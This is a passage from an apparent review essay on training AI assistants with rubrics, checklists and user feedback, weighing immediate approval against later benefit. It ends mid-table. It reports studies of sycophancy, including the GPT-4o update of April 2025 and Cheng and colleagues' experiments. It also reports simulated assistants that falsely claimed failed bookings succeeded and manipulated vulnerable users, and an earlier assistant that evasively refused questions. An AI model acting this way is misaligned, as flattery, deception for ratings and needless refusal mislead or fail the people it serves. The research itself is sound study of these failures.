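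Careful raters can catch some problems early. Nvidia's raters could search the web, so they might notice the wrong form in a reply about a visa, but they couldn't find out whether the application succeeded. An interviewer might learn that a user cares more about making up with a sister than about winning the argument. That would help an assistant write a better message, but it wouldn't show how the sister took it. To learn that, the developer would have to ask the user again after the message was sent, and could then also ask which part of the advice had helped.

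## The case for training on written criteria

With ratings, critiques and interviews, the developer collects opinions first and then works out a standard from them. A developer can also start with the standard, by writing a rubric and having a judge model check each reply against it. The main argument for a rubric is that people can read it. They can object to a criterion before training begins and rewrite it if the results are bad. A reward model learns its standard from thousands of comparisons, and nobody can read that standard off the model or remove the parts they dislike.

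Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) made an early version of this argument at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. RLHF typically relied on tens of thousands of human labels, which developers often kept private. Publishing them would not have helped much, because nobody can grasp the combined effect of so many labels. One of Anthropic's earlier assistants often refused controversial questions, and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable request, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. No one had written that rule down where it could be questioned before training.

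### From one constitution to a rubric for each request

Bai and colleagues replaced the human labels for harm with about ten principles in plain language, though people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The assistant answered harmful requests, such as one for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, then used a principle to criticise and rewrite each answer. After the assistant had been trained on the rewritten answers, a model used the principles to compare pairs of replies, and its choices replaced human ones in training the reward model. Crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm.

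Anyone could read the principles, and changing one didn't require new human labels, but the reward model between the principles and the assistant was as hard to inspect as any other. Ten general principles also leave a lot open. For example, a judge can't tell from a principle about avoiding harm which dose of a drug is safe.

Newer methods use a separate set of criteria, called a rubric, for each request. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) treat constitutions and rubrics as the same thing at different stages. A developer writes a constitution before seeing any request, and a rubric adapts its criteria to a particular request. Shan and Shao report that the developers of the Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 describe using rubric-like criteria in training or in preparing data, though often without much detail.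 GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include creativity and consistency over long dialogues.

### How Rubrics as Rewards works

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to questions whose answers a program can't check. It splits "Is this a good answer?" into several smaller questions that a judge model can answer.

OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote the criteria for about 20,000 medical questions. Given each question and a reference answer, it listed what a good reply should contain and labelled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, did the same for about 20,000 science questions.

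In one medical example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria, and the two essential ones are applying the formula correctly and recommending about 150 as the starting dose.

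During training, the assistant, Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 replies to each question. The judge model, GPT-4o mini, decides whether each reply meets each criterion. The score is:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met)/(sum of all the weights)

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, where a reply gets credit for avoiding the mistake. They train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which makes replies that score above the average of their group of 16 more likely and the others less likely.

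Mistakes in a written rule are easy to find. The weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.3, so a reply that met every criterion except the safe dose would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. But the safe dose is an essential criterion, which Gunjal and colleagues define as one without which the answer is invalid. The pitfall is also worded backwards. It begins "Does not mention the risks" of correcting the acidosis too quickly, so a judge that took it literally would reward a reply for leaving out the warning. A developer can fix either mistake by editing a line, which wouldn't be possible if a reward model had learned it.

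A second version gave the best results. In it, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the reply one overall mark from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, but it is no longer clear how much each criterion counted.

### What the rubrics added

Gunjal and colleagues compared this method with having the judge rate replies from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Training with rubrics raised the assistant's score by up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical test, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a rise from 20% to 26% would count as a 30% gain.

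A smaller experiment shows where the improvement comes from. The researchers trained the assistant on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had when scoring replies | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and reply | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
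| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone and a rubric alone each produced about two-thirds of the largest gain. Rubrics that a model wrote from good answers worked about as well as the physicians' rubrics.

The experiment compared rubrics with an AI judge's ratings, so it doesn't show that rubrics beat human ratings or a reward model trained on them. GPT-4o mini both supplied the training scores and graded the medical test, which favours an assistant that has learned to write answers that this model scores highly. GPQA-Diamond mostly avoids this problem because its questions have fixed answers, and the gain there was smaller.

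There is separate evidence that rubrics help the judge. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 answers that clinicians had approved and made a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning. Judges of every size picked the better answer more often with a rubric than without, and small judges improved the most.

The weights mattered less than one might expect. Assistants trained without the importance labels scored 38.8%, slightly above the 37.2% for those trained on the full rubrics, while those trained on only the essential criteria scored 34.9%. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because models are poor at anticipating serious mistakes, though the pitfalls' backwards wording may also have contributed.

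Separate criteria for each question worked better than a fixed list of four general criteria, such as being correct and concise. This complicates the argument that people can inspect a rubric, because the medical questions alone came with about 155,000 criteria, too many to debate one by one. Developers can still read the instructions that produced the criteria and look up those behind any score that seems odd, but this is less open than a list of ten principles.

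Careful review is more realistic when the same list of criteria is used for many cases. *Beyond Score Prediction* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, with equal weights, to train a model that gives feedback on school essays. The rubric has 166 yes-or-no items. One model drafted the items and tried them on 50 examples of good feedback. Five other models then proposed changes until their evaluations converged, and people revised the result.

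### A question about quitting a job

A user who has just argued with their manager might ask whether to quit. OpenAI's public standard for high-stakes personal decisions is that ChatGPT should help the user think the question through, not give an answer. A developer could turn this standard into one criterion and add four others.

The flattering reply is "That sounds awful, and you were right to stand up for yourself. Trust your instincts and hand in your notice." The candid one is "Were you thinking of leaving before today? Work out how long your savings would last before you decide."

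| Criterion | Weight | Flattering reply | Candid reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges that the argument was upsetting | 3 | met | not met |
| Builds the user's confidence | 1 | met | not met |
| Asks whether the user already wanted to leave | 2 | not met | met |
| Raises the question of money | 3 | not met | met |
| Leaves the decision to the user | 2 | not met | met |

The weights add up to 11. The flattering reply scores 4/11 (0.36) and the candid one 7/11 (0.64), so training would favour candour.

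If the developer raises the weight on confidence from 1 to 5, the weights total 15 and the flattering reply wins by 8/15 to 7/15, or 0.53 to 0.47. At a weight of 4, the two replies would tie. A reward model trained on thumbs-up ratings might also choose the flattering reply, but here the cause is a single weight, and a colleague can ask why it is so high.

The candid reply could also win under the new weights if it began with "That sounds awful", because it would then meet the first criterion too and score 10/15, or 0.67. If even a few of the assistant's 16 replies combined sympathy with hard questions, GRPO would make that combination more common.

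If the judge gave one overall mark instead, the developer could relabel confidence as essential but couldn't work out in advance whether that would change which reply won. With either method, the score depends only on the reply's content, not on whether the user was better off afterwards.

### Criteria written by physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) shows that experts can write criteria on a large scale. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations and, by Gunjal and colleagues' count, about 48,000 criteria. According to *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 medical benchmarks, 262 clinicians from 60 countries wrote them. OpenAI also worked with over 90 physicians on rubrics for longer conversations, as part of its work to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

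Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In two examples given by Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) in *Does the Citation Matter?*, a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The score is the reply's total points divided by the highest possible total. In the example about quitting, adding a sixth criterion that deducts 6 points for urging an angry user to resign would cut the flattering reply's score from its original 4/11 to −2/11 and leave the candid reply's score unchanged.

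Agnoli and colleagues used these criteria to grade AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. A thumbs-down would not have shown that their main weakness was leaving things out.

GPT-4.1 marks the responses in HealthBench, so the scores are only useful if it applies the criteria roughly as physicians would. To check this, OpenAI collected physicians' judgments on 34 of the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* and report that GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was 0.709 on macro-F1, which grades "met" and "not met" verdicts separately and averages the two. A perfect match scores 1. Physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered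 "met" would be right in 77% of cases but score only about 0.44.

Physicians don't agree with each other much more than they agree with judge models. In a random sample of 3,000 graded examples, Agnoli and colleagues found agreement of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians and 0.681 between physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports a less favourable result for other judge models, with agreement of 0.667 to 0.674 between the models and physicians and 0.728 between physicians, though it compared only 52 cases. Overall, a good judge model seems to agree with physicians about as well as another physician would, but physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so matching a physician is not a very high standard.

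Rewriting the criteria would probably remove only a little of the disagreement between physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variation in verdicts and differences between physicians for 2.4%. Most of the rest was specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest including more complete information in the conversations physicians grade, although missing information explained only about 3% of the disagreement.

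### Checklists against reward models

Unlike Gunjal and colleagues, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested rubrics against a trained reward model, in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. To produce checklists for 130,000 requests from WildChat, they had smaller models write replies of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then listed the ways a reply could fail as yes-or-no questions, each with a weight from 0 to 100.

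The large model then scored pairs of new replies from 0 to 100 on every question. When a program could check the answer, such as whether a text contains the letter R three times, the researchers averaged the program's result with the model's score. They used the weighted average across questions to choose the better reply in each pair, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO. For comparison, they repeated the training with pairs ranked by two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and by the same large model without a checklist.

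| What ranked the replies | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with a checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists did best on FollowBench and InFoBench, which measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. They were also the only method to improve the model on all five tests, including IFEval, where both reward models made it slightly worse. But the paper's title is too strong, because Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, which cover more general requests. Checklists are good at capturing what a user asks for, but people also prefer one reply to another for reasons they don't mention in the request.

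Skywork was also better than the checklist method at predicting which of two replies people had preferred, especially on safety, where it was right 93.0% of the time, compared with 71.4%. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that their method is no substitute for safety training.

A reward model's scores can look arbitrary. Skywork scored two acceptable sentences about a forest, both containing the word "dense", at 33.1 and 8.0, with nothing to explain the gap. A judge using a checklist that covered only whether the word was there and whether the sentence was coherent and grammatical gave them 97.3 and 96.6. Without a checklist, the same judge could give scores that were far too high. It gave 100 both to a correct Spanish translation and to a string of nonsense in several languages.

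Results also depended on how the researchers wrote the checklists. Questions based on the failures of real replies led to a FollowBench score of 75.3, compared with 72.8 for questions taken straight from the request. The researchers had to add a general criterion about answering the request directly, because early versions sometimes learned to write an overview of a reply instead of the reply.

### Rubrics learned from comparisons

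In the methods so far, the model that writes the criteria isn't trained to write better ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, add that training in a system called Rubric-ARM, which has two models based on Qwen3-8B. The first reads a request and writes a rubric. The second, the judge, reads the request, two replies and the rubric, and decides which reply is better. The training data are pairs of replies with the preferred one already marked.

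After initial training on existing examples, the two models train in turns. While the rubric writer stays fixed, the judge receives a reward of 1 for choosing the marked reply and 0 for choosing the other, plus a reward for addressing every criterion in the right format. Then the judge stays fixed, and the writer receives a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to choose the marked reply. Training both at once would be unstable because each would be learning from a model that kept changing. The judge trains first because the writer can learn little from an unreliable judge. Reversing the order lowered the system's average score on tests of reward models from 74.8 to 72.4.

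In one test case, a user asked whether a thumb war is physically or psychologically violent. One judge model, JudgeLRM, preferred a long reply about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM's first criterion was a hard rule that the reply must address whether a thumb war is violent, and its judge chose the reply that did.

Learning to write rubrics clearly improved results. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8, compared with 70.1 for an earlier system that trained the writer and judge separately and 58.9 for Qwen3-8B with instructions alone. Xu and colleagues also used Rubric-ARM to rank replies for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the checklist experiments. The model's AlpacaEval score rose to 47.1, compared with 36.2 when it was trained with checklists and 44.8 with Skywork. Its IFEval score was 80.4, compared with 78.6 with checklists.

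But this method still relies on the old preference data. The writer is rewarded for helping the judge reproduce the comparisons, so they determine what counts as a good rubric. If whoever made those comparisons tended to prefer flattery, the writer would learn to include "Builds the user's confidence" in a rubric about quitting a job, and might learn to leave out the question of money.

A defender could reply that Rubric-ARM at least puts the bias in writing, so a developer can see the criterion about confidence and delete it. The model that writes the criteria also never sees the replies, so it can't just invent reasons to prefer the one marked as better.

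This defence depends on the judge following the rubric. The judge is also rewarded for matching the old choices, and it can discuss every criterion without basing its decision on any of them. It might therefore learn to choose the flattering reply whatever the rubric contained. A developer could test for this by deleting the criterion about confidence and seeing whether the judge's choices change.

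## Whether quick approval and later benefit come apart

Follow-up questions, simulated outcomes, critiques and rubrics all take more work than a thumbs-up. That work is easiest to justify if the replies people immediately approve of often aren't the ones that help them later. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that this is a general problem with current training, which gives too little weight to long-term effects on people's thinking, relationships, emotions and identity. Anderson and colleagues make a narrower claim, about life advice.

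A direct test needs to measure both what the user thought of a reply at the time and what happened afterwards. Few studies do. The hindsight experiment with shoppers and the BITE trial measured both, but the shoppers' purchases were imaginary and the BITE trial had only eight participants. Most other evidence pairs an early rating with something less conclusive, such as an intention to apologise or a regretful message later in the same chat.

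### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

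The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test that tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. It had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results, and it decided to release the update.

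The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This is good evidence that a model can score well on quick approval and its developer can still regret releasing it. It is weaker evidence against the thumbs signal in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report the effect of removing only that signal. The company also gave no measurements of whether users of the new version ended up worse off.

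Quick feedback also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend and reached a verdict within two days. Quick feedback arguably failed in the small test and worked in the large one, but the large test exposed the public to the fault at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It later said it would also test for sycophancy before each release and block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

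OpenAI has since said, in an August 2025 post on what it optimises ChatGPT for, that it changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. Its system card for GPT-5, from the same month, describes a more direct remedy, which was to score replies for sycophancy and use the score as a reward signal in training. In early measurements on real conversations, sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with the latest GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

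That is a large improvement, but a sycophancy score, like a rubric, doesn't measure how things turned out for the user. Neither document explains how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction or how much it counts in training. Even long-term satisfaction is the user's opinion, which may be wrong.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced a similar failure in simulation the year before. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they used KTO to train assistants on ratings from simulated users. The assistants learned to say that a failed booking had gone through, and to encourage users' harmful habits, because such replies earned better ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, an assistant learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. The researchers had designed some of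 the simulated users to reward manipulation, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such ratings, but not how often real people give them.

### Thumbs-up ratings for Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used real ratings from Anthropic. They looked for conversations in which Claude might leave a user less in control of their own life. An assistant can, for instance, distort a user's beliefs by confirming that colleagues are spying on them, their values by ruling on whether their partner is a bad person, or their actions by writing intimate messages that they send word for word.

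A transcript rarely shows whether any of this happened, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for it, which Claude Opus 4.5 graded as none, mild, moderate or severe. Of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

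Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This held for distortion of beliefs, values and actions, and across subjects, so the reason isn't just that people rate relationship advice more generously than code.

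They also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. Some users had sent a message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Approval was well below average for conversations in which users' actions or values had been distorted. But it stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief, including cases where they had ended relationships or lost money because of it. Most of these users still held the belief.

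The low approval after regret is partly a result of the method. The grader often identified distorted actions from users' expressions of regret, and users who have just told Claude they regret what it led them to do are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The high approval from people with false beliefs is more informative, because they didn't have to be happy to meet the definition.

A follow-up rating detects only the harm that the user has noticed. Suppose assistant A harms 100 people and 80 of them realise it, while assistant B harms 150 but is so reassuring that only 60 realise it. A developer who surveyed everyone a month later would find 80 complaints about A and 60 about B, and training on the survey would favour B. To detect the rest of the harm, the developer would have to check something other than users' opinions, such as whether what users now believe is true.

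These results have several limitations. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful one. Many of the most worrying conversations ran to dozens or hundreds of messages, and people who stay that long may give higher ratings whatever the content. The grader was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so it could still have graded many mild cases as moderate.

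Users also choose whether to rate a conversation. Those who enjoy having their suspicions confirmed may press the button more readily than those who find it unsettling and close the window, so the ratings don't establish that Claude's users in general prefer such conversations. But this is less reassuring for a developer who trains on thumbs, because the training would use only the rated conversations.

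### What the reward model preferred

Developers usually combine thumbs ratings with other data, so a finished reward model might not have the same bias. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the user invites the assistant to take over, for example by asking it to confirm a suspicion or decide what to do. They kept the 360 that were most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether each reply was disempowering. The researchers then used the reward model to select the highest-scoring reply from groups of different sizes. The larger the group, the more the reward model's scores affect the result.

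For example, if half of all replies were disempowering, a reward model that always scored those replies lower than the others would select a disempowering reply from a set of four only 1 time in 16, because all four would have to be disempowering. A reward model that always scored them higher would do so 15 times in 16. One whose scores were unrelated to disempowerment would select a disempowering reply half the time, however many replies it chose from.

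Anthropic's reward model behaved most like the indifferent one. Giving it more replies to choose from did not substantially change the rate of disempowering ones. Although it did little to correct the behaviour, it had not learned the strong preference for disempowering replies that the raw thumbs would suggest, which supports mixing thumbs with other signals.

It is debatable whether it should have. The grader could count a direct answer to a moral question as disempowering, and it rated replies higher when they sent users back to their own values. But someone who asks whether they were wrong to miss a funeral may reasonably want an answer. Sharma and colleagues accept that people may have a robust wish to defer. They also accept that their grader was noisy, sometimes judging identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

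### Flattering advice about quarrels

Experiments, unlike Claude's records, can settle whether flattery itself changes what people think and how they rate the reply. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

They first showed that flattery is common. On general requests for advice, 11 leading models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

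In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. One of these experiments also varied how human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether it was said to come from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of the approving reply, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

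| Participant's answer | Imagined quarrel, varied tone | Imagined quarrel, varied source | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would come back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A developer who compared the two kinds of reply by their ratings would choose the flattering one. People who knew the reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who thought it came from a human, but it influenced them just as much. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

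This is strong evidence about ratings and intentions, because the researchers assigned the replies at random and got the same pattern three times. It is much weaker evidence about later benefit, because participants answered straight after reading or chatting and nobody checked whether they made up with their friend or sister. Participants were probably at fault in the imagined quarrels, since Reddit readers had blamed the person in their position. Nobody had established who was to blame in the real quarrels, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

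The comparison was also only between approval and disapproval, with no neutral replies and no group that received no advice. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The results therefore can't show whether a flattering chatbot makes people less willing to apologise than they would have been on their own. The difference may have come mostly from the disapproving chatbot making people more willing to apologise.

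### Advice that people followed

The UK advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues comes closer to measuring benefit because it followed up with participants weeks later. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and related matters into a single well-being score. About 95% of participants returned, an unusually high rate.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower, relative to their starting scores, than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference was only 0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to +0.04), and well-being in both groups had returned to roughly its starting level. The average didn't seem to hide harm to a minority either, since about 6–8% of participants in every group developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety.

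More than 60% of people followed the advice even when a model had graded it as high-stakes. People were also more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the assistant flattered them, though this is a correlation from an exploratory analysis.

In these results, people's mood at the end of a conversation unexpectedly made personal advice look worse than talking about hobbies, but a few weeks later there was no difference between the two. Talking about a problem can be unpleasant for a while, so training on immediate mood could teach an assistant to change the subject.

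The lack of a lasting gain doesn't show that the advice had no later benefit, though. Most of the hobbies group also followed some advice from the chatbot, so the trial doesn't compare advice with no advice. It also covered only one conversation. A general well-being score may not change when someone books a dental appointment or rewrites their CV, even if they are later glad they did.

Flourish, a purpose-built well-being app for students, did slightly better in a randomised trial reported in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026). Over time, students with the app improved on loneliness and belonging compared with the control group, and the analysis included students who hardly used it. The standardised effects were tiny, at 0.03 and 0.04, but they suggest that later benefit is possible when a product is designed for it.

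### Misjudging a task after finishing it

People's judgment does not always improve once a task is over and they have seen the result. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no such improvement in a 2025 trial of programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI.

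These people were experts in their own projects, had finished the work, and were answering a simple question about time, yet they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A follow-up rating would have recorded the same mistake. The usual assumption that people can judge coding help at once is therefore only partly right, because they can see whether the code runs but apparently can't tell whether they would have been quicker without help. Some may also have found the work less tiring with AI, which is a real benefit that completion times don't measure.

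The slowdown finding is out of date. METR continued the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the original group seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and didn't submit tasks they might have to do without it. The first trial's finding about self-assessment doesn't depend on whether AI slows people down today, but it comes from only 16 people.

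### Where people's ratings were a good guide

The best evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,500 people each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, which included choosing investments, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided after talking to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic, or without any chat.

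The ordinary chatbot was already biased towards its users, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported their first inclination. Even so, talking to it moved people away from that inclination. The gap between people who had leaned opposite ways shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann had surveyed expected it to grow. The chatbot also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. Apparently it supplied enough useful information to outweigh its flattery.

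The more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect. People rated it less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. A developer who followed their ratings would have picked the ordinary chatbot, which also did more to broaden people's view of the decision.

The two experiments compared different things, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues found. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorsed users about as often as leading products do with one that disapproved. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical chatbot with one that flattered users much more than existing products do. Both results would make sense if people like a moderate amount of flattery and dislike more. In that case, training on approval would make assistants only as sycophantic as people enjoy, though that level may be higher than the one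 that serves people best.

The subject probably matters too. Being told you were wrong to shout at your brother hurts more than being told your stock-market forecast was wrong, because few people base much of their self-respect on their forecasts. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between moral tasks and others, but their moral tasks were decisions such as how much money to give away. They also collected ratings immediately after each decision, so their study, like Cheng and colleagues', doesn't show what happens later.

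The question a developer asks users may also matter. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between three chatbots, those who picked the sycophantic one were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say its advice was the most objective. A developer who asked about understanding and usefulness separately might get better feedback without waiting for later outcomes.

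Asking people whether a reply was fair would probably work less well. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which participants tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. The sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme mainly by presenting one-sided facts, but people enjoyed them mainly for their validation. This suggests that an assistant could keep most of its approval by being kind while giving both sides of the argument.

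Making a model both pleasant and truthful may be hard in practice. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer, and the warmer versions made significantly more factual errors and agreed more often with false beliefs (reported in Oxford Internet Institute, 2026). The ordinary ways of making a model pleasant can therefore make it less truthful, even if kindness doesn't require that.

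### Rare cases and slow effects

Most requests to an assistant don't involve quarrels or conspiracy theories. About 40% of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied were about software, and severe problems were rare overall. For many everyday tasks, a thumbs-up may therefore be a reasonable guide to whether the reply helped. OpenAI still considers this feedback useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

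A low rate of harm doesn't guarantee a small effect on training, however. In the WildReward experiments, correcting a few hundred labels changed how one reward model treated refusals. In Williams and colleagues' study, an assistant learned to manipulate a group that made up 2% of its users. Misleading thumbs up concentrated in one kind of conversation can change how an assistant behaves there while its average quality looks fine.

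The evidence on both sides is limited by how short the studies were. Cheng and colleagues measured effects within a single session, as did Conlon and Schwardmann, while Luettgau and colleagues waited two to three weeks. Anderson and colleagues are most worried about harm that builds up through many small nudges. They cite press reports of people who lost sleep, withdrew from their families and became detached from reality over days or weeks of conversation, usually without any single catastrophic reply. We can't tell from these reports how common such harm is or whether the assistant caused it, but a single-conversation experiment could not have detected it.

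Short studies can also miss benefits that take time to appear. Someone whose assistant talks them out of a bad business idea may resent it for months but be grateful after two years. None of these studies lasted long enough to detect that change, and a developer who followed up after two weeks would record the user as unhappy.

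## Whether delayed outcomes can be turned into a training signal

Longer studies would show more about which assistants help people, but developers would still need a way to use the results to build a better one. One option is to give two versions of the assistant to different users, check weeks later how each group is doing, and release the better version. Another is to use the outcomes as rewards for single replies during training, as RLHF does with a reward model's scores. Comparing versions is expensive, but the statistics are well understood. Rewarding single replies is much harder because it is rarely clear which reply affected the outcome.

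### Comparing whole versions

If the developer assigns users to versions at random, illness, luck and everything else in their lives should balance out between large groups. The number of people needed in each group is about:

16/d²

Here d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

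A benefit of 0.05 standard deviations would be about a quarter of a point on the Satisfaction With Life Scale. Detecting it takes 16/0.0025, or 6,400 respondents per group. If one person in ten answers the follow-up, the developer has to invite 64,000 people per group, or 128,000 in total. Detecting a benefit half as large would take four times as many. Asking the same questions at the start reduces the number needed, because the developer can then adjust for how satisfied people already were. If the two scores correlated at 0.66, as in the six-year study of life satisfaction, about 3,600 respondents per group would be enough.

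OpenAI could easily invite 128,000 people, but no company could do so for every change it makes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities know about this problem. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Companies would probably have to reserve trials with follow-up surveys for major releases.

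As with thumbs-up ratings, a large sample doesn't help if the people who answer differ between the groups. Suppose two versions each help 70% of their users, but version B is warmer, so the people it helps are keener to answer and the people it fails are more likely to drift away:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users invited | 10,000 | 10,000 |
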